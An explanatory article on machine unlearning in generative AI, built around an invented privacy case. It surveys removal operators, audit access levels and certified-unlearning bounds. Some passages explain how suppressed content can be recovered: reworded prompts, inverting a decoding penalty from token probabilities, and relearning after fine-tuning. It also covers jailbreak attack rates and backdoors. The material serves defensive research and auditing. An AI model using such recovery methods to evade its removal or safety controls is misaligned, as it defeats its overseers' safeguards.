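# Unlearning as a defence in deployed generative AI, and whether removal can be audited

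## What removing content from a generative model means

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to remove something from a model after training, such as one person's data, a copyrighted song or instructions for making a toxin. Generative models produce text, images or music in answer to a prompt, and their providers are interested in unlearning because it could stop unwanted content from appearing without taking the model out of service. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) states the usual aim, a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the data in question. Whether anyone else can check a provider's claim that content is gone depends first on what "gone" means, and the word covers several quite different conditions.

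In this invented case, Hanna Brook is a retired piano teacher with no public life. Her home address, 14 Mill Lane, appeared in a choir newsletter, an old membership list and a web page that copied the list. A company scraped all three for training data, and its chatbot now correctly answers "Where does Hanna Brook live?" She asks the company to remove her address.

### From a stored record to the weights

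The company can delete the three pages from its storage in an afternoon, and the chatbot will still give the address. During training, a program repeatedly has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, and shifts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The newsletter shifted a great many weights slightly, as did millions of other pages, and all these shifts are added together in the same weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) bases its whole argument on the point that an engineer cannot treat the model as a database, as they can the training set.

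The same confusion arises with chat histories. In *删了聊天记录,大模型就真的忘了吗?*, 王 (2026) quotes Shi Zenglin, a professor at Hefei University of Technology, who explains that deleting a conversation removes the app's copy. But if a model has already trained on that conversation and linked a person to a birthday, the link remains in its weights, and the model can give the same date in a new conversation.

Researchers call the data whose influence should go the forget set, here the three pages, and the rest of the training data the retain set. Write F for the forget set, R for the retain set and A for the training procedure. The company's present model is then A(F ∪ R). The model it would have had if it had never collected the three pages is A(R), the retrained reference. An unlearning operator is any procedure that turns the existing model or system into one meant not to produce the unwanted content.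 By the classical criterion, an operator succeeds if its result is statistically close to A(R). "Statistically" matters because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data give different weights. The comparison is between the spread of models that each procedure tends to produce. (Certified unlearning means a proof of such closeness.)

In their survey *Generative Model Unlearning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider this criterion a poor fit for generative models. Hardly anyone can afford to compute A(R), and a model can be close to it and still reveal the content when a query is reworded. They define the target, the content to be removed, by how it appears in use: a range of queries that could elicit it, a test for whether an output contains it, and a range of material that must stay available. For Hanna Brook, the queries include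 paraphrases and the reverse question, "Who lives at 14 Mill Lane?" The test asks whether an answer connects her with the house. The most important material to keep is the boundary content, which is closest to the target: the street, the choir, other people called Brook. The target is the connection between a person and a place, so information about each should stay available.

### Why providers want removal and seldom retrain

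The oldest motive for removing content is privacy, since the law in several jurisdictions lets people demand that their personal data be erased. Copyright is now another motive. In *Can AI Unlearn Music?*, Houghton (2026) warns musicians that AI firms claim they can remove music from a model after training, and is suspicious of the claim.

Removing content is harder when the goal is safety. An interim international report on AI safety, prepared for the 2024 Seoul summit, suggested that unlearning could help remove capabilities useful for making explosives or biological weapons. Bogen and colleagues object that such knowledge often has no clear boundaries. A provider can find and remove a file containing the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, but the formulas of many toxic molecules follow from school chemistry, which few people would want a model to lack.

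When training data contains sexual images of children, or of people who never consented, the presence of those images is itself an offence or an injury. Bogen and colleagues think that deleting them from the data may be necessary whatever the model outputs, though still not sufficient.

Retraining without the forget set would meet the classical criterion exactly. According to IBM's *원하지 않는 콘텐츠를 “잊도록” 대형 언어 모델을 학습시키기*, retraining to remove unwanted data takes months and costs millions of dollars, whereas its researchers completed one unlearning run on one of Meta's Llama language models in 224 seconds. This comparison slightly overstates unlearning's advantage, because the figures are IBM's own and the short run lowered a toxicity score from 15.4% to 4.8%, which is a different task from removing one person's data. Still, a gap between months and minutes explains why providers look for shortcuts.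 Retraining also discards all the computation spent on the old model, and removal requests keep arriving. A company could collect a few thousand requests and retrain once for the batch, but it would have to retrain again for the next batch, and Hanna Brook's address would stay in the deployed model while she waited.

In 2001, Gert Cauwenberghs and Tomaso Poggio showed how to subtract examples from a support vector machine, a comparatively simple kind of classifier, without retraining it from scratch. The present field began with Cao and Yang's 2015 paper, *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They wanted systems to lose data along with its "lineage", meaning everything derived from it, for security as well as privacy. For example, if an attacker has slipped false examples into an anomaly detector's training data, the operator needs to remove them. The European Union's top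 court had issued its "right to be forgotten" ruling the year before, and Google removed more than 170,000 search links in October 2014 to comply, according to Lehigh Engineering's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, passed in 2016 and in force from 2018, then gave researchers a lasting reason to ask what erasure means for a trained model. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) reduced the computation needed for exact removal by dividing the training data among separately trained sub-models, so that a deletion affects only one of them. In 2023, Google's public unlearning challenge still used a model that guessed ages from photographs of faces. Such a model chooses from a fixed list of answers, whereas a generative model can produce almost anything. As attention moved to generative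 models, the field took on a second aim, keeping chosen content out of the output. Bogen and colleagues counted 810 papers on unlearning up to early December 2024, 428 of them from that year.

### The layers of a deployed system

The second aim made it possible to intervene in many more places, because a chatbot consists of much more than its weights. The table shows how a typical system processes the question about Hanna Brook. The system handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words.

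| Layer | What happens to the question | What the provider can change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An input filter may stop the question. Otherwise the system joins it to standing instructions, the system prompt. | The filter, or an instruction never to give private addresses |
| Retrieval store | A search over stored documents adds matching passages to the prompt. | The documents, for example by deleting the newsletter |
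| Weights | The model computes a probability for every possible next token. | The weights themselves, by retraining or by smaller edits |
| Decoding | A rule picks tokens according to those probabilities. | The rule, for example by penalising the address |
| Output filter | A program inspects the answer before the user sees it. | The filter, so that it blocks answers containing the address |

One layer can undo a removal made in another. If the newsletter is also in the retrieval store, even a perfectly retrained model will read the address there and repeat it.

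A provider can suppress content during decoding without changing the weights. Feng and colleagues describe a common scheme with the formula Q(y|x) = P(y|x) · exp(−η · s(x,y)) / Z(x). P(y|x) is the probability that the weights give to output y for prompt x, s scores how strongly that output resembles the target, η sets the severity of the penalty, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the target is an address, the weights give it a 60% chance, and the penalty multiplies that by 0.01. P stays the same, but the chance of the address appearing falls to about 1.5% after rescaling. A person who asked a hundred times would still probably see it at least once.

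In a privacy case, a system that uses a filter to block "14 Mill Lane" reliably generally has to keep some record of it, so the company still holds the address that Hanna Brook asked it to delete. Filters also protect only the system they belong to. When a developer publishes a model's weights for download, as Meta does with Llama, anyone who downloads them can run the model without a filter.

### Three claims a provider might make

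A company that says it has removed someone's address from a model may mean any of three things: suppression at deployment, robust access control, or removal from the model's own distribution of outputs. Feng and colleagues ask providers to state which they mean when outsiders can reach the model only through an interface. The distinction is just as useful when outsiders can see more of the model.

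**Suppression** means that the system no longer gives the address under the queries that the company considered, whatever the weights still hold. Feng and colleagues measure this by applying the presence test to the system's answers and averaging over a set of standard queries. A stricter version takes the worst average over all the rewordings that the provider says it covers. The result depends heavily on which queries are chosen. A system might pass a thousand direct questions and still name Hanna Brook when someone asks which members of the choir live on Mill Lane. An answer of "I don't know" proves little by itself because the model may only have learned to refuse, as Shi points out in the report by 王. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which standard tests suggested successful forgetting, but changed questions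 or strategic prompts suggested otherwise.

**Access control.** The company concedes that the model may hold the address but claims to prevent people from extracting it, even if they try to get around the safeguards. For Hanna Brook, this could mean removing her address from the retrieval store, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and keeping the weights on the company's servers. This is a stronger promise than suppression because it covers deliberate attacks, but it holds only while the safeguards are in place. If the company builds a second product on the same model without the filters, the promise fails even though the weights haven't changed. Some lawyers would accept this general kind of protection. *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle* (Mishra, 2026) quotes Nikhil Narendran of the Indian law firm Trilegal, who considers complete forgetting impossible at present and wants safeguards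 that keep the information from surfacing.

**Removal** means that the model itself no longer holds the address, even with every filter switched off. This can mean that the weights no longer carry the influence of the forget set, or that they no longer hold the target, and one does not guarantee the other. The retrained reference is free of the influence by construction, but it could still work out the address if the retain set included a notice mentioning "Hanna Brook of Mill Lane" and a street directory listing the residents of every house except number 14. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about a deleted telephone number. Their real example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still produce figures that closely resemble Mickey Mouse, because the licensed pictures include people's own photographs from places like Disney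 World. Since the character was in the training data, this is better evidence that a forget set can easily be too small than that models can invent what they never saw. Enlarging the set also creates problems. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a company that is asked to delete a person's photographs should also delete family pictures, or those where she stands in the background.

No version of the removal claim covers information that users supply themselves. Someone who already has an address that was removed from the model can type it into the prompt, and the model can then reason about it as before.

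Which claim Hanna Brook needs depends on her concern. If she fears that a stranger will come to her door, good access control may protect her, but retraining the model won't help if it can still work out her address. If she objects to the company having used her data without consent, filters don't address her complaint, and the company has to remove the influence of the three pages.

### What a checker can see

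One common test that bears on that influence is membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given example was in a model's training data. In a simple form, the tester compares how well the model predicts the choir newsletter with how well it predicts similar newsletters known to be absent from its training data, and treats an unusually good prediction as a sign that the model trained on it. ZDNet Korea's *[기고] AI 모델은 과연 잊을 수 있는가*, a column from a law firm, notes that such inference may remain possible after a company has deleted the original data. A result about the newsletter does not establish whether the chatbot will give the address, which the model could have learned from another page.

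An auditor's other options for checking a removal claim depend on access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor sees only outputs, as a customer does, and a refusal from a filter can look exactly like a refusal from a model that lacks the information. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as token probabilities. These might show that the address, "14 Mill Lane", is still the model's most likely continuation, although the decoding rule always blocks it. White-box access gives the auditor the full weights. The auditor can then run the model without its filters, or run what researchers call a recovery test, which trains the model a little further on other text to see whether the address comes back.

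## How unlearning operators defend a deployed system

A company that wants to keep Hanna Brook's address out of its chatbot's answers can retrain the model, overwrite a few of its weights, add a component, or leave the model unchanged and control its input and output text. Feng and colleagues sort unlearning operators into five families along these lines. They specify which output distributions each family can reach, because that limits what a provider can truthfully claim afterwards. In the formulas below, θ₀ denotes the deployed model's weights and θ the weights after unlearning.

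### Training the model to erase and retain

The most widely used operators train the model further on a new objective:

minimise L_erase(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

L_erase is high while the model still produces the target, L_retain is high when the model gets worse at everything else, and λ sets the balance between the two losses.

For text, the plainest version is gradient ascent with a retain term. The error that ordinary training reduces, called the loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The gradient ∇L lists for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Unlearning keeps this rule for the retain set R and flips the sign for the forget set F:

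θ_new = θ − a · ∇L_R(θ) + b · ∇L_F(θ)

Here a and b are step sizes. Suppose the model completes "Hanna Brook lives at" with her address 60% of the time, and treat the address as a single token. The loss is 0.51. The program changes the weights to increase this loss, and the probability drops to perhaps 55%. It then takes an ordinary training step on retained text, such as other choir newsletters, to repair what the first step disturbed. After many such rounds, the probability of the address is 1% and the loss is 4.6.

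Nothing in the formula stops the program there. At a probability of one in a million the loss is 13.8, and it can keep rising without limit. The push on the address's score is also proportional to 1 − p, so it is strongest when the model has almost stopped giving the address. (In ordinary training, the same factor makes the push fade as the model approaches the right answer.) The weights can therefore keep changing uncontrollably. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Pang and colleagues in which plain gradient ascent raised a small model's perplexity to around 10⁷¹. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so guessing uniformly at random would have given about 50,000, the size of that model's vocabulary.

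Two fixes from 2025 address this instability. Bu and colleagues divide each gradient by its own length, so that a large forget gradient can't overwhelm the retain gradient. Garg and colleagues proved that ascent drives some of the model's internal scores towards infinity, and they pass the weight update through a sine function, which never exceeds one. According to Shankar and colleagues, the sine version stays stable on a model with 70 billion weights, where the ordinary version breaks down.

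Every operator in this family relies on the erase examples covering the target. If every example begins with Hanna Brook's name, the program never directly penalises an answer to "Who lives at 14 Mill Lane?" The company also has to pay for the computation, have a good sample of the retain set, and keep the three pages until the run ends, because the gradient is computed from them.

Image generators need a different erase term. A diffusion model starts from random noise and cleans it up in steps. At each step it estimates the noise in the current picture x, once with the prompt c and once without it. The difference between the two estimates, ε(x,c) − ε(x), is the direction in which the prompt pulls the picture. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, from 2023, Gandikota and colleagues reversed that direction. If the target is a painter's style, the model being trained makes a half-finished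 picture from the painter's name, and a frozen copy of the original model computes both estimates for that picture. The program then trains the working model to respond to the name with

ε₀(x) − g · [ε₀(x,c) − ε₀(x)]

where g sets the strength. Afterwards the painter's name steers pictures away from the painter's style. The method needs only the name, and no paintings. It protects other content indirectly, by changing only selected layers.

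### Steering by preference

It is sometimes easier to say which of two answers is better than to define the target outright. Nobody can list every dangerous recipe, but people can agree that a refusal is better than any one of them. Preference operators train on such pairs, with a wanted answer y⁺ and an unwanted answer y⁻ to the same prompt x:

maximise the average of [ln Q(y⁺|x) − ln Q(y⁻|x)] − κ · D(Q, P)

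Q is the new output distribution, P is the old one, and D measures how far Q has drifted from P on content the model should retain. The constant κ penalises this drift.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses only the unwanted answers. Let r be the new model's probability for the unwanted answer divided by the original model's. NPO minimises

(2/β) · ln(1 + r^β)

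where β shapes the curve. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and so is the multiplier, which means that the first step is identical to gradient ascent. With β = 1, the multiplier falls to 0.18 once the address has dropped to a tenth of its old probability, and to 0.02 at a hundredth. The push dies away by itself, so the model is much less likely to collapse. But it dies away while the address still has some probability left. A hundredth of 60% is 0.6%, or about six answers in a thousand.

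A model's probabilities always add up to one, so making the address less likely also makes other answers more likely. Suppose the model gives "14 Mill Lane" 60%, "the corner house on Mill Lane" 10%, and everything else 30%. If the program drives the first answer to zero and the others keep their proportions, the second rises to 25%, and a stranger can still find the house. Shankar and colleagues call this the squeezing effect and regard it as a mathematical consequence of how language models compute probabilities. But the mathematics guarantees only that the probability moves to other answers, which needn't be paraphrases. A provider who also trains the model to say "I don't know" can shift the probability to that harmless answer instead.

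Preference steering works best when the pairs include cases close to the boundary, such as a safe chemistry question next to a dangerous one. Someone has to write or judge those pairs, and the program has to keep the original model in memory for comparison.

### Editing the part that carries the target

Localised editing first searches for the weights or directions linked to the target, then changes only those. The edited model's parameters are θ = θ₀ + Δ, where θ₀ denotes the original parameters and the change Δ must stay within S, the set the search found.

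The idea comes from work on correcting facts. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing, 2022) finds the layer that most strongly encodes a fact, then makes the smallest change to one weight matrix there that alters the fact. The matrix turns a vector for "Hanna Brook" into a vector that leads later layers to "14 Mill Lane". The edit gives that input a new output while changing the outputs for other inputs as little as possible. The fact may also be encoded in places other than the layer ROME finds.

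Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), from 2024, interferes with the target halfway through the model. Each layer hands a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, describe the procedure. The program fixes a random target for the activations. When the model reads forget text, training steers the activations h towards that target. When it reads retained text, training holds them near the activations h₀ of a frozen copy. With c·u for the random target, a direction u multiplied by a constant c, the program minimises

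‖h(x_F) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²

Later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the subject comes up, so they have little to build an answer from. This approach suits a whole field, such as methods for growing dangerous viruses, better than one woman's address, because "Hanna", "Brook" and "Mill" all occur in other text that the model should still process normally.

In an image generator, the natural place to edit is cross-attention, the layers where the emerging picture takes in information from the prompt. Each of these layers multiplies the vector for a word by a matrix W. To remove a painter, an engineer looks for a new W that treats the painter's name t as if it were a bland substitute s, for instance "art", and treats every word k on a list of words to keep as before:

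minimise ‖W·t − W₀·s‖² + Σ ‖W·k − W₀·k‖²

This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so it needs no training run. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota et al., 2024) uses this approach. But the edit targets particular words, so a prompt that describes the painter's best-known picture without naming him may get round it.

Some recent work uses small edits against jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training) as well as for unlearning. Rezkellah and Dakhmouche (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Meets Adversarial Robustness via Constrained Interventions on LLMs*, look for the smallest change δ to a layer that keeps its output at least a distance ε from the vectors of forbidden concepts:

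minimise ‖δ‖² subject to ‖o(x; θ₀ + δ) − c_i‖ ≥ ε for every forbidden concept c_i

On a standard set of harmful requests, the success rate of attacks after the edit fell from 11% to zero on a Llama model and from 30% to about 6% on a Mistral model. The evidence for unlearning is much weaker. The perplexity of forbidden words rose by 8% to 59%, depending on the model and the word list. In one typical case, it rose from 8.8 to 12.7, which means the average probability of each forbidden token fell only from about 11% to about 8%, so the model could still easily produce the word.

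Applying a local edit takes little computation, but finding the right place to edit can take a lot. Local edits also work only if such a place exists. Feng and colleagues describe this condition as coverage, meaning that the edited part must account for the target under every form of query and exclude the neighbouring content that should survive.

### Subtracting a direction or adding a module

Some providers would rather build a removal once and reuse it. In the survey's notation the new weights are

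θ = θ₀ + M − Σ α_k · v_k

where M is an added module, each v_k is a direction in the space of all weights, and α_k says how far to move against it.

Task-vector negation, which Ilharco and colleagues described in 2022, is the simplest case. To make a model less toxic, an engineer copies it and trains the copy on toxic text until it reliably produces such text. Subtracting the original weights from the copy's weights gives v, the change that training made. If one weight went from 0.40 to 0.46, its entry in v is 0.06. The engineer then subtracts αv from the original weights, where α sets the size of the change. With α = 0.5, that weight ends at 0.37, and millions of others shift the same way. The engineer can adjust α without retraining.

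Subtracting v assumes that it contains little besides toxicity. If the toxic text came mainly from online arguments, v also contains information about slang and short sentences, and subtracting it makes the model worse at both. Feng and colleagues therefore consider this family of methods a natural choice for removing styles, concepts and habits, but only a secondary choice for a single protected document.

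A module can be very small. Many engineers use a low-rank adapter, which stores a change to a large matrix as the product of two thin ones. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 numbers, while the matrix has 16.8 million. Providers can store one module for each purpose and combine them. They can also remove a module, and so can anyone else who receives the model and the module as separate files.

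### Controlling the prompt, the retrieval store or the decoding

The last family has two formulas. The provider can transform the input, so that the model sees φ(x) in place of x:

Q(y|x) = P_θ₀(y|φ(x))

Here φ might add an instruction to the system prompt or drop a document from the search results. Or the provider can penalise the output during decoding, with the formula from the previous section:

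Q(y|x) = P_θ₀(y|x) · exp(−η · s(x,y)) / Z(x)

Both contain the original weights, θ₀, rather than a new θ. When the provider removes φ or sets η to zero, the old distribution returns exactly. Even with the penalty in place, multiplying each probability in Q by exp(η · s) and rescaling recovers P. In the earlier example, the penalty cut the probability of an address from 60% to about 1.5%. Someone who can read the token probabilities and knows that the penalty was a factor of 0.01 can multiply the 1.5% by 100, rescale, and get the 60% back. A rule that sets the probability to zero prevents this calculation, but it also leaves the weights unchanged.

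Many businesses can only add controls around a model, because they build products on another company's model and reach it through an interface that only accepts and returns text. They can't compute gradients or edit layers. Feng and colleagues accept these controls as useful but object to calling them removal unless attempts to recover the suppressed content have failed. The controls also move computation from training to use, because every question may need a rewritten prompt, a check by a second model or slower decoding.

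After a provider deletes a document from the retrieval store, the model can still reveal facts it learned from that document in training. If the company deletes the choir newsletter from the documents its chatbot searches, the prompt no longer includes Hanna Brook's address, but the model's weights still carry it. *Deletion Isn't Enough* (Tavakoli and Sanderson, 2026) attributes the problem to providers withdrawing records when the breach is the system stating a fact. The model may also piece the fact together from documents that remain. The risk from memory is greatest when the store holds public web pages, since the model probably trained on the same pages. It is lower when a firm uses an off-the-shelf model to search its private files, because the model never trained on them.

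To show how such a leak could be measured, Tavakoli and Sanderson built a small system in which a keyword search over Wikipedia supplied passages to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They asked it 1,000 factual questions before and after deleting the source pages and rebuilding the index. The system disclosed the fact 17% of the time before deletion and 0.5% of the time afterward. Part of this drop may be due to refusals, which counted as no leak and rose from 12% to 26.5% of responses. A larger model that remembers more of Wikipedia could well leak more.

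Tavakoli and Sanderson also tried leaving the pages in the index and filtering them out of each set of search results. Disclosure fell to 1.0%, but on 8,268 permitted questions the search's ranking score, which rewards putting the right page near the top, dropped from 52.3 to 40.4. With deletion instead, it was 52.7. They attribute the drop to weaker pages moving up to fill the gaps. This is hard to accept as a full explanation, because removing entries from a ranked list can't push the remaining pages down. The loss may come from the way this filter worked. The two researchers describe the figures as illustrations of an audit method on one system, so the figures are not evidence of typical rates.

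### Which threats each family can meet

Whether these defences are good enough depends on the attacker. Shankar and colleagues distinguish three levels of defence. The lowest is behavioural suppression, described earlier. Representation-level attenuation weakens the traces inside the model, so recovery takes more effort. True forgetting means equivalence to the retrained reference, and only this level holds against someone who has the weights. Shankar and colleagues assign a minimum level to each of five threats. The last column of the table adds the operators that fit best, drawing on Feng and colleagues' discussion of matching operators to targets.

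| Threat | Who exploits it | Minimum defence | Operators to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised personal data | Someone who knows the model's type and tests what it trained on | Attenuation | Erase-and-retain training for documents; localised edits for a person |
| Hazardous knowledge | Anyone from a casual user to a holder of the weights | True forgetting | Erase-and-retain training or RMU, plus input and output controls |
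| Copyrighted text | A customer who gets the model to repeat a passage | Suppression | Any family; a decoding control or filter may be enough |
| False associations | An ordinary user who believes the answer | Attenuation | Erase-and-retain training or a corrective edit, plus control of retrieved evidence |
| Backdoors (hidden triggers planted in training data) | The person who planted the trigger | True forgetting | A localised edit, if engineers can find the pathway |

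None of the methods that Shankar and colleagues reviewed reliably achieves true forgetting. Under their mapping, unlearning therefore does not yet adequately defend against the two most serious threats, hazardous knowledge and backdoors. They rate gradient ascent, NPO and fact editing as suppression. They give a somewhat higher rating to methods that estimate how far each forget example moved the weights and try to reverse that change, because these methods target the traces themselves. However, the estimates are rough in large models.

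The limits of unlearning operators matter less for a company that keeps its weights private. Most of its attackers can only send prompts, and several partial defences together may stop nearly all of them. The same operators offer much less protection for a model that anyone can download.

The copyright row overstates how well suppression works, because suppression does nothing for a publisher who objects to the training itself. False associations raise a different problem, since many of them come from no particular training example that the model could be made to forget. As Shankar and colleagues point out, a model can invent a false statement by mixing up true ones.

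A drop in successful attacks is also easy to misread, because it may reflect a narrow list of attacks or an undisclosed filter. Feng and colleagues treat the attacker's tricks as part of the range of queries that a defence has to cover, so a provider that reports such a drop should state which attacks it tried.

### Damage to what lies nearby

An operator can defeat every attack and still be a bad bargain. Feng and colleagues express the whole task as a trade-off:

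minimise D + λ · B + μ · C, subject to R ≤ ε

R is the rate at which the target still appears under the worst of the covered rewordings, and ε is the highest rate the provider will tolerate. D is the average change in the model's behaviour on everything it should keep, and B is the change on boundary content. C measures the computing and data that unlearning uses and the delay it causes. The weights λ and μ reflect how much the provider cares about B and C.

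B needs its own term because an average score would hide it. If 20 questions in a 10,000-question test concern Mill Lane and the choir, and unlearning makes the model fail all 20 but changes no other answers, the overall score falls by at most 0.2 percentage points. The provider can then report that the model is as good as before, even though the chatbot can no longer tell users when the choir next sings.

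This over-removal happens because gradient ascent makes the model less likely to predict all of the newsletter's text, including the concert dates, the conductor's name and ordinary English as well as Hanna Brook's address. In 2025 Xu and colleagues proposed a narrower objective, Forgetting-MarI. It compares the next-token predictions the model should make given all the data with those it should make given the retain set alone, and penalises only the difference. The model therefore keeps the concert dates if a local paper in the retain set also printed them, but it also keeps the address if another page in the retain set gives it. This is the right behaviour for a company that wants to remove the influence of one document, but it doesn't help Hanna Brook unless the forget set includes every page that mentions where she lives.

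A poorly chosen target does similar harm. Rezkellah and Dakhmouche used a custom list of forbidden words that included "justice", "judgment", "discipline" and "fear" as well as "grenade". They tested whether the edited models resisted attacks and how unlikely the words had become, but not whether the models could still describe a trial. The usual damage from preference steering is excessive refusal, so a model trained to avoid the topic of poisons may also refuse to help a parent whose child has swallowed bleach.

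Narrowing the target to spare related knowledge leaves more rewordings through which the content can return. Providers have to choose λ, which weighs removal against the loss of that knowledge, and they can't use mathematics or engineering to decide how many concert dates a model should lose to remove one private address.

### Later defences and further requests

A deployed model receives many updates. A company might train it to refuse dangerous requests in January, unlearn a set of personal records in March and reduce its stereotyping in May. Meng and colleagues tested whether such steps undermine one another. They used six models with between one billion and about eight billion weights, far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, and six defences: two for safety, two for privacy (NPO and RMU) and two for fairness. They applied two defences from different areas to each model, one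 after the other, and tested both orders, for a total of 144 combinations. They did not test combining two defences in a single training run.

For each pair of defences, the study measured how much of the first defence's gain the second reversed. If S₀, S₁ and S₂ are the levels of the risk targeted by the first defence at the start, after the first defence and after the second, the reversed share is (S₂ − S₁) / (S₀ − S₁). On the smallest Llama model, for example, 46.7% of harmful requests still succeeded after the first defence, DPO, a standard form of safety training on pairs of answers. Unlearning with NPO then reduced the privacy risk but raised the success rate of harmful requests to 51.0%, reversing 23% of the safety gain.

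In 57 of the 144 combinations, the second defence achieved its own aim but weakened the first. Any increase in risk counted as weakening, so some of these losses were trivial. In 31 of the 57, the second defence reversed more than a tenth of the first defence's gain. Each combination had only one training run, so chance may explain some of the smaller effects.

Unlearning weakened the earlier defence in 22 of 48 cases when it was applied second. When it was applied first, later defences weakened it in only 9 of 48 cases, mostly by very little. The privacy measure was narrow, so these counts are only tentative evidence that a provider should unlearn first. It checked how much of a known answer the model could still predict word for word, and a model could pass while giving the same fact in other words. Order clearly matters for particular pairs. On the smallest Llama model, RMU after DPO reversed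 31% of the safety gain, whereas DPO after RMU slightly improved the privacy result. Model size and type also matter. NPO after DPO reversed 70% of the safety gain on the smaller Gemma model but increased the gain on the larger one. The most consistent damage came from a form of safety training that uses artificially disturbed inputs, which reversed between 19% and 72% of the fairness gain in all twelve cases where it followed a fairness defence.

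To look for a cause, Meng and colleagues measured the direction in which the first defence had moved the models' activations and checked whether the second moved them back. In eleven selected cases, the activations moved back in all eight where protection was lost and in none of the three where it was not. They then added a penalty for backward movement to the second defence's training. In six conflicts, this eliminated or nearly eliminated the loss of protection and kept at least about 97% of the second defence's benefit. Six hand-picked cases are a small test, but the penalty takes few enough resources for providers to try.

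Ordinary training after release can bring removed content back. An obvious precaution is to make the model resist change, but this could also stop it learning anything new. Some earlier defences checked only what the model could do before its weights were changed again, so a model that had lost the ability to learn could pass. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tries to block the return of the removed content, or target, without blocking other learning. The method trains a copy of the unlearned model on the target answers, records the resulting weight changes, and applies them to both the defended model and an undefended reference. It then trains a small module so that the defended model still suppresses the target but otherwise matches the changed reference. In tests on Llama and Qwen models, the method cut relearning of the target by roughly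 30 percentage points on average and raised accuracy on new tasks by 3.5 points. When the reference did not receive the weight changes, relearning stayed about as low, but accuracy on new tasks fell below that of the undefended unlearned model.

Repeated removal requests combine these problems. Feng and colleagues represent them as a chain, P → Q₁ → Q₂ → … → Q_K, in which each operator starts from the model produced by the previous one. Small losses can add up. If each removal cut the model's remaining abilities by 0.1%, it would have 37% of them left after a thousand removals. Real losses may not compound this regularly, but the survey notes that performance can fall sharply as the number of targets grows. Removals can also interfere with one another, so that removing what the model knows about one person partly restores what it knew about another. Deleting the records that are easiest to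 extract may also make related ones easier to extract, which researchers call the onion effect.

The families of unlearning operators handle accumulating removal requests differently. ROME deteriorates as edits pile up because it treats related facts, such as those about the same street or family, as independent. Its successor MEMIT spreads edits over several layers and can handle thousands. Stored directions are easy to subtract one after another, but where two of them overlap, the shared part is subtracted twice. Filters leave the weights unchanged, but after ten thousand requests the company has to check every answer against ten thousand entries. Meng and colleagues paired defences from different areas, so their results do not show how one removal affects the next. A provider that promises to honour requests as they arrive would have to retest the earlier removals after each new one.

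## Theory: what can be proved about removal

Retesting a removal after every update catches only the failures that the tests are designed to detect. A proof could cover every possible test, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Researchers have such proofs for some unlearning operators, but few apply to the operators that providers run on large language models. The proofs also limit only how much influence the forget set still has, not what the model can output.

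### A limit on every test

The classical criterion compares the distribution of models that unlearning would produce with the distribution from retraining without Hanna Brook's three pages. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, call unlearning exact when the two distributions are identical. Someone given a single model could then only guess which process had produced it.

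Certified unlearning allows a limited difference. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, give the usual definition. Let U be a model that the operator produces, and V a model from a reference procedure that uses only the retain set. For every set S of possible models,

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[V ∈ S] + δ

and the same inequality holds with U and V exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact.

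The definition limits auditors because any test, however clever, sorts the possible models into those it flags and those it passes. Let S be the models that the auditor's test flags as still carrying the pages' influence. Flagging a model from the reference procedure is a false alarm, and α is the probability of that. The inequality then caps p, the probability of flagging the unlearned model, at e^ε·α + δ. The exchanged inequality, applied to the models that the test passes, gives 1 − α ≤ e^ε·(1 − p) + δ, which rearranges to p ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ − α). Both caps hold, so the smaller one is the auditor's limit. With δ = 0 the limits are:

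| ε | Highest possible detection rate with 5% false alarms | With 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 36.9% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 99.3% |

At ε = 0.1, an auditor can flag the company's unlearned model only slightly more often than one that never used the pages. At ε = 5, the certificate is still valid but hardly limits this difference. Because ε sets only an upper limit, a test may find nothing even when ε is large. If a test detects influence 60% of the time with 5% false alarms, ε must be at least ln(0.6/0.05), or about 2.5. Experiments can therefore refute a claimed ε but not confirm it.

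The limit is the same for black-box and white-box auditors, because everything a black-box auditor observes follows from the weights. The limit assumes that the auditor has only the unlearned model. Someone who kept a copy of the old model can compare the two, which the definition does not cover.

A sensible certificate needs a δ far smaller than one divided by the number of people who might request removal. An operator that retrains properly 99% of the time and otherwise returns the old model unchanged would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, yet it would ignore about ten out of a thousand separate requests.

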